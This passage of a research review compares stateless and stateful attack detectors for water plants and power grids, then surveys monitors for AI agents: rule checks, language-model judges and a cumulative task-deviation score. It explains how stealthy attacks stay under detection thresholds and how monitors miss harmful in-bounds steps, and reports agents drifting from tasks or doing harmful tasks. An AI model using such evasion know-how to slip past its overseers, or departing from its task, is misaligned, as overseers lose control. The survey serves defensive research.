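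The largest model allowed the least deviation at every setting. With that model, an undetected attacker would need more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three for either of the others. The result for the smaller nonlinear model is uncertain, because another chart in the paper shows the pH staying above 5 throughout a four-minute attack with that model. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

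The published comparison covers only settings that produce a false alarm about every half minute to two minutes on average, which few operators would tolerate for long. A higher threshold would produce fewer alarms but allow more undetected deviation.

### Records from a working utility

Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large US water utility with over 100 controllers. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5 percent never changed, 5.3 percent switched between a few values and 3.2 percent varied continuously. The team tested only the continuous signals. They didn't know which commands affected which signals, so they used autoregressive models, which don't need the commands.

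The researchers inserted false readings into the recordings, and each undetected attack lasted ten minutes. The stateful test again allowed less deviation. In the published charts, the deviation stays below about 160 units under the stateful test and reaches several hundred under the stateless one. The paper doesn't give the units, so we can't tell from the charts whether either deviation would have been dangerous. The recordings were also already complete, so no controller could react to the false readings.

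A better model also reduced the deviation that could stay undetected here. The team found 4,310 pairs of signals that tended to move together, and chose one pair with a correlation of 0.9996, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used both signals allowed less undetected deviation than a model of one signal, whichever test they combined it with. This assumes that the attacker falsifies only one of the two signals.

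The "largest" deviation in these experiments is the largest the team found. They tried several patterns of false readings on the utility's data and used the most damaging one from then on. They didn't rule out a more damaging pattern, so the true maximum may be higher.

### The simulated power grid

US power grids run at 60 hertz, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. Urbina and colleagues simulated a grid with changing demand, started an attack after 50 seconds and measured how far the frequency moved. They combined each test with two models, one that used only past readings and one that also used the controller's commands.

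The choice of model affected the undetected deviation more than the choice of test. The deviation was between about 8 and 20 hertz when the model used only past readings, and below about 0.7 hertz when it also used commands. A real grid would disconnect equipment long before the frequency moved by 8 hertz, but the team let the simulation continue to compare the models. The stateful test allowed less undetected deviation with either model, and only the stateful test with the model that used commands kept it within 0.5 hertz.

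It isn't clear which kind of attack these figures describe, because the team published the same chart twice, once for false actuator signals and once for false sensor readings.

The stateless test did better when its threshold was below the CUSUM's allowance, which meant a false alarm every 2.4 seconds. The companion report found the same exception in a second simulated grid with 14 nodes. There, the stateless test allowed smaller frequency deviations when false alarms came less than 80 seconds apart, and smaller voltage deviations when they came less than 5 seconds apart. The frequency deviations in that grid were at most about 0.035 hertz under either test, far below the danger level.

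### Controllers that correct accumulated error

The type of controller can also limit the damage. A proportional controller responds to the present error, so twice the error produces twice the correction. A proportional-integral controller also adds up past errors and keeps increasing its correction until the error disappears, so, like a CUSUM, it reacts to small errors that persist.

Urbina and colleagues tested both controllers against false actuator signals, with a monitor that saw the controller's commands but not the false signals. With proportional control, an attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz without being detected. With proportional-integral control, the controller's correction kept growing, and the monitor's model predicted how that correction should change the frequency. To stay undetected, the attacker had to reduce the false signal until it had no effect,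 and the frequency returned to 60 hertz.

The temporary deviation could still be large. Under proportional-integral control, false actuator signals caused a bigger frequency error than false sensor readings did, but only briefly. Even a brief swing matters if it is enough to damage a generator.

The choice of controller made no difference to the lasting effect of false sensor readings, because a controller can only correct the error it receives. If the sensor reports 60 hertz when the true frequency is 60.3, the accumulated error is zero, so the controller makes no correction.

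The actuator results assume an attacker who knows in advance how much electricity people will use. Urbina and colleagues point out that no real attacker could know this, so actuator attacks would be more likely to be detected in practice. They also warn against giving every generator a proportional-integral controller, because several controllers in parallel can make the grid unstable.

### Bounds for the chi-squared test and CUSUM

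Murguia and Ruths calculated limits on undetected deviation instead of measuring it. Deviation here is the error an attack causes in the monitor's estimate of the plant's state. They compared the stateless chi-squared test with a CUSUM that adds up the same squared residuals.

The calculation assumes a linear plant in which disturbances die out by themselves, normally distributed noise, and a Kalman filter that has settled before the attack. It also assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, can falsify every sensor and never sets off an alarm. If disturbances grow instead of dying out, the error can increase without limit under either test.

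In the long run, the ratio of the two bounds is

chi-squared bound / CUSUM bound = √(chi-squared threshold / CUSUM allowance)

The square root appears because both tests use squared residuals. The CUSUM's threshold isn't in the formula because it affects only the start of an attack, and that effect fades.

With two sensors, the allowance must be slightly above 2, which is the average of the squared residuals in normal operation. The chi-squared threshold depends on the false-alarm rate. The table shows the ratio for an allowance of about 2 and one reading a second.

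| False-alarm rate | Time between false alarms | Chi-squared threshold | Ratio of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 seconds | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 17 minutes | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 hours | 18.4 | 3.0 |

Murguia and Ruths write that the chi-squared bound is at least twice the CUSUM bound for false-alarm rates from 0.01 to 0.1. Their formula gives a ratio of only 1.5 at a rate of 0.1, and the ratio reaches 2 only when the rate falls to about 0.018. They also write that the two bounds are equal at a rate of 0.63, but the formula gives 0.37. These look like arithmetic slips, and they don't change the conclusion. Most operators would want far fewer false alarms than one every 100 seconds, and the CUSUM's advantage is larger at those lower rates.

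In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the ratio was only 1.28. Murguia and Ruths set the allowance to 6, twice the minimum. An allowance close to 3 would have raised the ratio to about 1.8 but would also have needed a higher CUSUM threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

That higher threshold lets a larger residual go undetected at the start of an attack. The next table uses their reactor settings to compare the largest residual that can go undetected on the first step with the largest that can go undetected indefinitely. The residuals are relative to normal noise, and the CUSUM starts at zero.

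| Test | First step | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, threshold 9.83 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CUSUM, allowance 6, threshold 4.10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM, allowance 3.15, threshold 12.32 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

A CUSUM test with a low allowance best limits a lasting attack, but it lets the largest single sudden deviation go undetected. An operator who fears slow damage would choose this setting, while one whose equipment can break within one step might prefer the chi-squared test.

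Tunga and colleagues calculated how the bound changes when a chi-squared test adds up its values over a moving window. With three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the stateless chi-squared test allows the squared residual to stay at 7.81 indefinitely. A window of four steps lowers this to 5.26 per step and a window of fifty lowers it to 3.59, while a CUSUM with the lowest possible allowance permits 3. A fairly short window therefore provides most of the benefit. They also found that the stateless test could beat the CUSUM only at false-alarm rates of about 40 percent or more.

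### Later studies

*Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Umsonst, 2019) applied the 2016 measure to two simulated systems of connected water tanks. Each attack lasted 100 steps, and the average time between false alarms ranged up to about 1,500 steps. In both systems, the chi-squared test allowed more deviation than the CUSUM or an exponentially weighted moving average.

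Which of the two stateful tests allowed less deviation depended on the settings. A weighted average that gave the latest residual a weight of 0.2 or 0.4 allowed less than the CUSUM, but one with a weight of 0.8, and so a much shorter memory, usually allowed more. As the time between false alarms increased, the deviation barely rose under the CUSUM but rose faster under the weighted average. Umsonst therefore expects the CUSUM to allow less deviation than at least some of the weighted averages when false alarms are rarer. The CUSUM in this comparison also had twice the minimum allowance, so a lower one could have improved its results.

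These studies support the 2016 findings but aren't fully independent of them. Justin Ruths co-wrote the 2016 study and both papers on the chi-squared bounds, and Henrik Sandberg, who also co-wrote the 2016 study, supervised Umsonst's thesis. The later work relies on simulations and calculations, so the tank and acid experiments remain the main tests on physical equipment.

*Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) uses the measure to choose thresholds. It studies whether an operator could reduce the average undetected deviation by switching between two thresholds at random. Suppose the undetected deviation is 2 centimetres with one hour between false alarms, 4.5 with five hours and 6 with nine. Switching evenly between the one-hour and nine-hour thresholds gives an average deviation of 4 centimetres. The average of one and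 nine hours is five, and a fixed five-hour threshold would allow 4.5 centimetres, so switching seems better.

Anand and colleagues prove that switching lowers the average deviation whenever the curve flattens as false alarms become rarer, and they give conditions under which the curve flattens for both the chi-squared test and the CUSUM. For a chi-squared test with one sensor, part of the curve steepens instead, and switching there raises the average deviation.

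The comparison depends on averaging the times between false alarms. If an operator spends 45 hours at each setting in the example, the first produces about 45 false alarms and the second about 5. Overall, that is one false alarm every 1.8 hours, whereas averaging the two settings' times gives five hours. An operator who cares about the total number of alarms may therefore gain nothing from switching.

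A more serious limitation of all these bounds is that they assume the attacker never sets off an alarm. Operators expect some false alarms, so an attack could cause a few without standing out. Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, found that under a CUSUM, attacks that cause about as many alarms as normal noise can produce larger deviations than attacks that cause none. Tunga and colleagues warn that such attacks can make the deviation arbitrarily large unless the operator adds other detection methods.

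## What do checks across several signals add?

A check that compares several signals can catch a false reading or a stuck valve while every value is still in range. GeCo, a detector that learns how each signal depends on the others, caught 101 of 114 recorded attacks on four industrial systems, with 12 false alarms. In the same test, the four simple checks on single signals (range, rate of change, steady time and histogram) caught 90, with 34 false alarms. But an attacker who controls all the data a monitor reads can defeat any of these checks.

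### From an open valve to an alarm

The plausibility check on the water tank already compares several signals. If the inlet valve is open, the outlet pump is off and 3 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 1.5 square metres, the level should rise by 120 millimetres in a minute. With a tolerance of 20 millimetres, the alarm goes off if the sensor reads 700 millimetres throughout that minute.

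The alarm doesn't show which signal is wrong, but a flow meter on the inlet pipe helps narrow this down. If the meter reads 3 litres a second, water is entering and the level sensor is probably at fault, or the tank is leaking. If it reads zero, the valve has probably stuck.

The tolerance also has to allow for delays. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, note that normal switching can briefly violate such rules, and that a rule can only cover flows that the plant measures. If a tank has a second outlet with no meter, its water balance will look wrong whenever someone opens that outlet.

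### Rules written by engineers

Engineers have written dozens of rules for the SWaT treatment plant. One requires the flow behind the inlet valve to exceed 0.1 whenever the valve is open. Another requires the ultraviolet unit to be off when too little water flows through it. Some rules test the controller instead of the physics, for example by requiring a pump to stop when the tank it fills is nearly full. These can catch a controller whose commands don't follow from its readings.

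*GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 such rules from earlier publications. After dropping 14 duplicates and 16 rules that caused many false alarms, the team ran the other 33 on the SWaT recording. They caught 19 of the 36 attacks with three false alarms. In Wolsing's 2026 tests, the plain range check caught more attacks (24) but also raised more false alarms (seven).

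The rules did worse partly because many SWaT attacks are crude enough for a range check to catch, and partly because the rules cover only part of the plant. Nijsse and colleagues found that five rules detected 12 of 35 SWaT attacks and nine rules detected 20. They also cite an audit in which similar rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks.

Writing more rules takes a lot of work. Wolsing and colleagues mention experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board who spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) suggests reusing standard rules for common units, such as a valve and the tank it feeds, and taking the details from existing engineering documents. Engineers still write rules for the relationships they expect, though, and *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016) warns that they may miss other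 patterns in the data.

### Learning readable rules

A program can look for these relationships in recorded data instead. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) describes a rule learned by comparing normal runs of a SWaT simulator with runs that used deliberately altered control code. The rule detected all 15 of the SWaT attacks that the simulator could reproduce. The other 21 attacks would have had no effect in the simulator, so this result is weak evidence about the full set of 36.

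GeCo learns one equation per signal from normal operation. It predicts the signal's next value from its present value and up to three other signals, whose effects it either adds or multiplies. The program tries every combination, fits the coefficients to the data and keeps the equation with the smallest errors. For the first tank at SWaT, it found

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

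An engineer can check this equation by eye. The level stays the same if no water moves, and inflow raises it by about as much as an equal outflow lowers it. With an inflow reading of 2.5 and no outflow, the equation predicts a rise of 0.49 millimetres a second. If the level reading freezes, GeCo gets a residual of that size every second.

A CUSUM then adds up each signal's residuals separately. Its allowance is the average residual in training plus one standard deviation, and its threshold is the highest sum reached in training times a safety factor. In one SWaT attack that kept a pump switched off, no single residual clearly stood out, but the sum crossed the threshold.

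### GeCo against other detectors

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors on SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL. One of the five, Invariant, mines yes-or-no rules from data, and another consists of the four simple checks. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with the number of false alarms in brackets. As in Wolsing's 2026 tests, alarms within a minute of an attack don't count as false.

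| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 86.1% (4) | 78.6% (0) | 90.0% (8) | 100% (0) |
| Four simple checks | 75.0% (18) | 64.3% (8) | 88.0% (4) | 71.4% (4) |
| Invariant | 86.1% (182) | 42.9% (2) | 50.0% (12) | 100% (865) |
| Seq2SeqNN | 75.0% (36) | 64.3% (7) | 26.0% (14) | 14.3% (1) |
| TABOR | 55.6% (27) | 57.1% (3) | 46.0% (4) | 14.3% (2) |
| PASAD | 44.4% (14) | 35.7% (3) | 16.0% (51) | 78.6% (32) |

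GeCo caught at least as many attacks as any other detector on every system. It caught four more attacks than the simple checks on SWaT, two more on WADI, one more on HAI and four more on BATADAL. On HAI it also raised twice as many false alarms as the simple checks, so the extra work brought almost no benefit there.

GeCo's alarm was on for 79 percent of the attack time on SWaT but only 32 percent on WADI. The simple checks covered 87 and 44 percent. An operator who needs one warning per attack would probably prefer GeCo, but one who uses the alarm to judge when an attack has ended might not.

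Problems with reproducing the other detectors may again have lowered their scores. Invariant's developers had reported catching every attack on WADI, but the reproduction caught 43 percent. GeCo's safety factor was 8.02 on HAI and between 1.3 and 1.5 on the other three systems. An operator with no recorded attacks to test against might not have found the value for HAI, though on BATADAL a wide range of settings worked about equally well.

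In a fifth test, the team applied GeCo with default settings to a simulated chemical process. It caught all five attacks, including three that were deliberately subtle, without a false alarm.

GeCo also beat the 33 expert rules on SWaT, detecting 31 attacks to their 19, with one more false alarm. This doesn't prove that learned relationships are better than written ones, because the expert rules came from several unrelated publications and checked each moment separately, while GeCo had a CUSUM for every signal. Nobody has tested the expert rules with a CUSUM, so some of GeCo's lead may come from tracking deviations over time.

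Training GeCo took 15 hours on SWaT and almost 47 days on WADI, where it had to try about 74 million equations. Once trained, it checks a set of readings in less than two milliseconds. The training data should be free of attacks, because GeCo can learn an attack as normal behaviour. When the team left two attacks in the training data, the share of the remaining attacks that GeCo caught fell by 12 percentage points on HAI but didn't fall on the other three systems.

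Because each alarm belongs to one signal, operators know where to start looking. Wolsing and colleagues showed six industrial engineers GeCo's alarms from three attacks, plus one false alarm. The engineers misread one of the 18 attack cases. Three engineers recognised the false alarm, and two others said they couldn't find an attack.

### Neural networks that predict many signals

A neural network can also learn how signals depend on one another, but its rules are harder to read. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) trained networks to predict or reconstruct many signals together and raised an alarm when the errors stayed large.

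The BATADAL attacks are a useful test because the simulated attackers replaced some readings with data recorded at the same hour on a normal day. A monitor that checked only those readings would have had nothing to detect. The networks caught all seven attacks in the part of the recording that the researchers used, with the help of related signals that the attackers hadn't replaced. In one attack, a tank's level looked normal, but nearby pressures didn't fit that level.

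Kravchik and Shabtai then assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network, and searched for false readings that would harm the plant without causing an alarm. They found such readings when the network modelled only one water level. When they added a second signal, the only false readings that passed were too close to normal to drain the tank.

This is a striking result for one extra signal, but it comes from recorded data, not a working plant. The search started from attacks already in the SWaT recording, so it may have missed others that would have worked. The researchers also left out signals that behaved differently in the test data, a choice that requires hindsight, as in the range-check tests on SWaT.

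The neural networks did not always beat simpler methods. On SWaT, principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that summarises signals by their linear relationships, scored 0.88 out of 1 when applied to short stretches of data. The two kinds of neural network scored 0.87 and 0.84. On WADI, the better network scored 0.75 and PCA scored 0.68. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend trying PCA first.

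### Residuals that are too regular

The checks so far measure the size of a disagreement, or residual. In normal operation, residuals should also be random, so an attacker who keeps them small may still leave a pattern. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, built a monitor that uses two statistical tests to check for such patterns.

The first test checks whether the residuals are balanced around zero. It ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. For residuals of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the ranks of the positive residuals add up to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the one negative residual has rank 2. Over a long window, a large difference between the two sums suggests that something is pushing the readings to one side.

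The second test checks the order of the residuals by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of rises or falls. A window of 100 random residuals should contain about 66 runs, so far more or far fewer would be suspicious.

The researchers simulated a small ground vehicle with a falsified speed sensor. One attack shifted the residuals to one side, and the other gave them a repeating pattern. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm when tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

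| Test | No attack | One-sided residuals | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance test | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Order test | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Stateless threshold | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The last two rows of the table are low because the researchers chose attacks that wouldn't raise the alarm rate of the threshold test or the CUSUM, so the table can't show which test is best overall. Each randomness test caught one attack and missed the other. In another simulated run, the CUSUM caught an attack that both randomness tests missed, so an operator would need to run the tests together.

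The monitor treats a sensor as compromised only when its alarm rate rises well above the expected level. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is therefore usable even on a vehicle that takes 20 readings a second, where it produces about one false alarm every second. Measuring the alarm rate over a longer window detects subtler patterns but slows the monitor's reaction.

Bonczek and colleagues repeated the test with a real vehicle and a falsified direction sensor. Both attacks steered the vehicle into a forbidden area. The threshold test didn't detect them, but the alarm rate of the matching randomness test rose. The experiment didn't include the CUSUM.

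In *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek and Bezzo (2020) describe a monitor that needs less storage. At each step, it checks whether the squared residual, relative to normal noise, is above or below its usual median. One counter tracks a surplus of values above the median, and another tracks a surplus below it. With the settings they used, each counter should raise an alarm on about 17 percent of steps, and the monitor flags a possible attack if a counter's alarm rate falls outside the range of about 10 to 23 percent.

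The monitor is stateful despite the title, because it keeps the counters and a running estimate of the alarm rate. It doesn't store a window of past readings.

Bonczek and Bezzo tested their monitor only in simulations of a ground vehicle. Two attacks pushed its alarm rates out of the band without changing the CUSUM's alarm rate, but Bonczek and Bezzo had designed those attacks themselves to evade the CUSUM. They acknowledge that their monitor ignores the size of a residual, so they pair it with a CUSUM.

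### Combining the present with the past

Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, trained a classifier to recognise an attack that keeps residuals too small for a CUSUM to accumulate. Its inputs were the current command, sensor reading, predicted reading and residual, along with four sums over the past two minutes, one each for the commands, the residuals, the changes in the actual reading and the changes in the predicted reading.

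The researchers collected three days of data from a real tank at SWaT, in normal operation and under the attack, which was designed to make the tank overflow. The best of nine classifiers, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had a precision of 99.4 percent and a recall of 99.6 percent. A support vector machine had a recall of only 15 percent with the same inputs.

The random forest's false-positive rate was 0.04 percent, or about 35 false positives a day at one reading a second, although several in a row might reach the operator as a single alarm. With extra simulated noise, the share of attack readings the random forest missed rose from 0.4 percent to as much as 4.5 percent.

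These figures show that the classifier can recognise more of an attack it has already seen, but not that it would detect a new one. It learned from labelled examples of the same attack that it later had to detect. The training and test sets also came from a random split of the data, so a test reading could be nearly identical to a training reading taken one second earlier, with almost the same two-minute history.

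It's also unclear how much the history helped, because the researchers didn't report results for the four current values alone.

### When the monitor's own data are false

A monitor has only the data it receives, so it cannot distinguish an overflowing tank from a normal one if both send exactly the same valve, flow and level readings. This is true whether it uses a rule, a statistical test or a neural network. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked nuclear centrifuges in Iran, exploited this limit by sending harmful commands to the equipment while replaying valid readings to the supervisory system.

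Cross-signal checks work when the attacker has falsified only some of the data. Wolsing and colleagues argue that to stay hidden from GeCo, an attacker would have to falsify nearly all of a plant's signals at once, and consistently. That is very hard for someone who controls one sensor, but much easier for someone who controls the network that feeds the monitor.

Researchers disagree about which attacker to plan for. Kravchik and Shabtai cite a study in which an attack evaded a neural-network detector. The study assumed that the attacker could also fake the detector's data feed. Kravchik and Shabtai consider such an attacker less realistic than one who controls some sensors, particularly where the sensors are spread over a large area and report to a protected control centre. That seems right for a remote pumping station, but attackers sometimes get further into a system, as Stuxnet did.

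The usual response is to give the monitor independent sensors. Bonczek and colleagues describe earlier methods that can reconstruct a system's true state as long as fewer than half of the sensors are compromised. If three level sensors read 800, 800 and 500 millimetres, the monitor can ignore the third. But if an attacker falsifies two of the sensors in the same way, the majority reading is wrong.

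Monitors can also read the same signal at more than one point. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two versions of one set of rules at SWaT, the first running inside the controllers and the second on a separate system that read the plant's database. Someone who tampered only with the database could mislead the second version but not the first.

None of these studies estimates the cost of the extra equipment. The majority rule needs three sensors to withstand one false level reading and five to withstand two, and each sensor needs maintenance and calibration. Sensors that no one has tampered with also disagree, like the two at the cooling site that differed by two degrees, so more sensors can mean more false alarms. Sensors that share a cable or a controller aren't independent, since one intrusion could falsify all their readings.

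Tapping a second channel may need only modest hardware. Ghaeini and colleagues used Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, to read the network that links sensors to controllers, and a central server to read the supervisory network. But the attacker in their study sat between the sensors and the tap, so the detector still received false readings. A separate channel helps only if it picks up the signal before the attacker can change it.

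## What do tests on AI agents show?

In most tests on AI agents, monitors that combine evidence from several steps or sessions catch more misuse than monitors that evaluate each step or session alone. In one comparison at equal false-positive rates, combining evidence across sessions raised recall from 55 to 65.8 percent. In another test, however, language models given a whole run did about as well as those given a single step.

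These studies compare stateless and stateful monitoring, and almost none of them involves a numerical range check. They therefore can't show whether range checks on an AI agent would catch as much as range checks at a water plant.

### How an agent differs from a plant

A monitor can calculate the water tank's next level from the present level, the valve and the pump. An AI agent's actions are tool calls and text, and no physical law predicts the next one. After reading an invoice, an agent might pay it, email a question about it or look up the supplier, and any of these could be right. A monitor can sometimes predict what a tool call will do, but it can't calculate which call should have come next, so it has no residual in the industrial sense.

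Numbers also capture less of the harm an agent can do. A range check works for the amount of a refund, but the harm in an email usually depends on what it says and who receives it. Most monitors for agents therefore use a language model to read the action and rate how suspicious it looks. The monitor then compares that rating with a threshold or adds it to earlier ratings.

Researchers have to run a language-model monitor on a sample of harmless work to count its false positives. They have no formula for predicting false alarms from the model's ratings, whereas engineers can measure a water sensor's noise and calculate the time between false alarms from it. The monitor's false positive count may also change when users start asking for different kinds of work.

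A plant's history is also easier to assemble than an agent's. The same sensors report every second for years, and operators know which readings belong to the tank. An agent may finish its task in eight steps, which leaves little time for weak evidence to build up. Related steps may also be spread across sessions or accounts, so the monitor must first link them.

Undetected deviation has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, because an agent's distance from its proper state has no physical unit. Most of the studies instead report recall and false positives, but recall depends on which attacks the researchers chose. One study also counts the harmful steps an agent completes before the monitor intervenes, which is closer to a measure of damage.

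### Rules on single tool calls

Written rules on tool calls are the closest equivalent to a range check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One example requires the user to confirm any bank transfer to someone outside the family. A few rules contain numbers, such as one for self-driving cars that applies when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres.

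Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent. The first controlled a household robot and was given tasks that could cause fires, spills or broken objects. Without the rules, it carried out 79 percent of the tasks in the worst of ten hazard categories, but with them it carried out none in any category. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent.

One rule about pouring stopped 96 of the hazardous tasks. For example, a robot might find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and start to pour. The first four steps are harmless, and the rule stops the fifth because a laptop isn't on its list of things that may get wet. The monitor can identify the dangerous step without a record of the earlier ones, as long as it can detect what is under the mug.

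The self-driving cars obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. One scenario had a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour in fog or rain, the closest any of these studies comes to an ordinary numerical limit.

The third agent wrote and ran code, and received 750 risky instructions. Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90 percent of the unsafe code, but that figure depends on what counts as unsafe. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79 percent. But 58 of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent hadn't written the faulty code that the instruction asked for. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91 percent. Of the 31 remaining misses, 22 came from a single category of security flaw.

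A flag didn't always mean harm, either. When people reviewed the flagged programs, they let 58 of them run because the code was harmless.

The team wrote these rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that rules can express known dangers but are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has listed. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87.26 percent of the remaining risky code. Some of its rules were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples, while others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, including water for a houseplant. In the driving scenarios, o1's rules prevented five of the eight violations.

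*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that another set of rules correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, including eight with several steps. The developers designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the result mainly confirms that the software follows the rules.

Rules do much worse on problems they weren't written to catch. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied AgentSpec to runs in which an agent gradually departed from its task through ordinary-looking steps. The test used three default rules, which cover deleting files, uploading data and opening system files. The rules detected none of the departures and raised no alarm on 99.1 percent of the harmless runs.

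This is the nearest thing to a direct test of rule-based limits on in-range sequences, and the score of zero is unsurprising. Someone who knew about these departures could have written rules for some of them, so the score doesn't show how well AgentSpec works overall.

The advantage of such rules is that they are quick to check. In tests by Wang and colleagues, checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run by the robot or the coding agent lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

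### What a single step leaves out

Replacing the rules with a language model doesn't solve the problem if the model still gets too little information. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models direct access to a computer and asked them to carry out 52 harmful tasks in a sealed test environment. Four monitors, each built on a different language model, checked the agents as they worked. On average, the monitors detected 77 percent of the harmful tasks, compared with 83 to 100 percent of harmful requests that needed only a single answer.

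Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of context in low-level actions. Copying a folder of photographs could be a routine backup or the first part of a theft, and the command is the same in both cases. When the monitors saw only the agents' actions and not their written reasoning, average detection fell to about 65 percent in the published results.

The reasoning may not account for all of that difference. Monitors that saw it also saw the user's original instruction, which in the photograph example openly described the transfer as unauthorised. The two averages also cover slightly different tasks, because the team left out immediate refusals when there was no reasoning to read. Monitors may not be able to rely on written reasoning for long. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly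 solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Tian and colleagues also had a model summarise each interaction and then combine the summaries into a report on the whole run, which improved detection by up to 13 percent. They published this comparison for only one of the nine agents.

All of these figures describe harmful tasks only, and the study gives no false-positive rate for the monitors.

A study by He and colleagues examined the same question using nine measures of a single step, such as how uncertain a language model was about it. They applied the measures to runs in which every step used legitimate tools, and reported the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. The best measure reached 0.735, and most did considerably worse.

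Many of the defences that developers supply with agents also miss harmful actions that stay in bounds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes these defences as mostly rules about a single call or prompt, and cites a benchmark in which chains of individually harmless calls achieved the attacker's goal more than 90 percent of the time. The paper adds that a benchmark must record where the agent's data came from to test history-based rules properly.

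One remedy is to write rules about sequences. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, and a program turns the policy into an automaton like Schneider's. The automaton checks each tool call. The agent can read the policy, so a refusal may help it find a permitted way to finish the task.

### Adding up departures from a task

He and colleagues instead keep a running score, much as an industrial monitor does. At each step, their monitor, RGE (role, goal, evidence), checks whether the agent is still within its role, is still pursuing the user's goal, and has evidence for what it does. Before the run starts, a language model lists what the task requires. The model then fills in a form about each action, with entries such as "fully consistent" or "clear expansion" of the task's scope. Fixed formulas turn these entries into a single deviation u,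 which is close to zero when the agent is doing what the user asked.

The running score is

sₜ = 0.85 × sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

and the monitor raises an alarm when it passes 0.65. If the deviation stays at 0.2, the score goes 0.20, 0.37, 0.51, 0.64, 0.74, and the alarm comes on the fifth step. A constant deviation below 0.0975 never causes an alarm, because the score loses 15 percent of its value at each step and levels off before reaching the threshold. The decay does the same job as the allowance in a CUSUM.

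In one test, the user asked the agent to set a computer's volume to maximum. The agent did so by the fourth step but carried on with unnecessary checks. The next two steps had deviations of 0.47 and 0.38. Neither passes the alarm threshold of 0.65 alone, but together they brought the score to 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38 = 0.78. In a similar case with a financial question, deviations of 0.33 and 0.35 brought the score to just under 0.65, and the monitor raised no alarm.

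The full test used 248 recorded runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks, averaging about eight steps each. In 80 of them, the agent did what the user asked. In 81, it left the task at a known step, for example by pursuing a different goal. In the other 87, it appeared to make progress without doing what the task required, or kept going after finishing.

He and colleagues ran five existing monitors on the same recordings. The table shows results for the 81 runs in which the agent left the task, averaged over the three kinds of task. Results for monitors that used a language model are also averaged over three models. F1 scores are out of 100.

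| Monitor | What it judges | F1 | Harmless runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, three default rules | Each action | 0.0 | 99.1% |
| Language model as judge | Current step | 28.6 | 99.1% |
| Language model as judge | Last three steps | 32.3 | 99.6% |
| Language model as judge | Whole run, afterwards | 29.5 | 99.6% |
| Strict auditor | Current step and up to six earlier ones | 66.0 | 3.4% |
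| RGE | All steps so far, compared with the task | 86.2 | 99.1% |

The three language-model judges in the table give the best evidence on whether memory helps a monitor. Judges that saw three steps or the whole run performed about the same as the judge that saw one step. The whole-run judge was a separate system with its own instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it suggests that a monitor needs to be told what to look for in the history. The judges had to decide whether the agent's behaviour was safe, and an agent that reads a few extra files may be safe without doing what the user asked.

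RGE had some advantages in this comparison. He and colleagues built the departures themselves, in categories that match the three things RGE checks, and they didn't tune the other monitors to detect them. With the two larger language models, RGE caught 78 of the 81 departures and raised at most two false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. With the smallest model, RGE did noticeably worse on clinical tasks.

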